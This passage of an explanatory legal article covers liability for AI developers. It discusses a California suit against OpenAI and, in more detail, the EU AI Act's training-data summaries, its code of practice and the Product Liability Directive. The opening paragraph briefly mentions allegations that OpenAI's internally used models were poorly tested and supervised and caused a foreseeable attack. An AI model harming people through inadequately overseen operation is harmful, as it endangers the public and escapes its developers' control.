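California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which let a court order a company to end a danger to the public. It first faults how OpenAI tested and supervised its models during development, rather than the pretraining data or a release. Ramakrishnan had warned that product liability would miss harm from models a company uses internally, and this case involves such harm.

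All of these claims remain allegations. Apart from Garcia, the claimants say little about the models' pretraining data. This suggests that a developer who prepares a defence about web data would be answering an argument that few claimants are making. It isn't evidence that the data was harmless, because lawyers choose the theories they can prove.

### Europe's rules on training data

The European Union regulates the data more directly. Article 53 of its AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. This duty has applied to new models, including open-weight ones, since August 2025. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and describe in general terms the measures they took to remove illegal content.

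The Act doesn't require developers to remove all harmful text. The summary of training data is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, and a summary of a trillion words can't show whether a particular libel was among them. But a victim could use it to show that a developer had trained on a notorious website, and a developer could use it to show that it had filtered its data.

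The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories promise to take appropriate measures against such risks, and the code's examples include "filtering and cleaning training data", training the model to refuse requests, and screening its inputs and outputs. Developers can therefore choose other measures if they work, but an official code that lists filtering as an option would make it harder for them to argue in court that no reasonable company filters for safety.

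A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that is still open in America. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, which could include a firm that retrains someone else's model. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

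Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants don't have to prove that the developer was careless, for example in choosing its data. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover a false accusation that only damages someone's reputation. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so it is open to dispute whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect in the software or merely information.

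The directive has its own version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. They can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include records of how it filtered its data. If the company refuses, they must presume a defect.

A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what could have been discovered, regardless of what the developer knew, so it would fail for a developer that never sampled its corpus or tested its model if existing methods would have revealed the defect.
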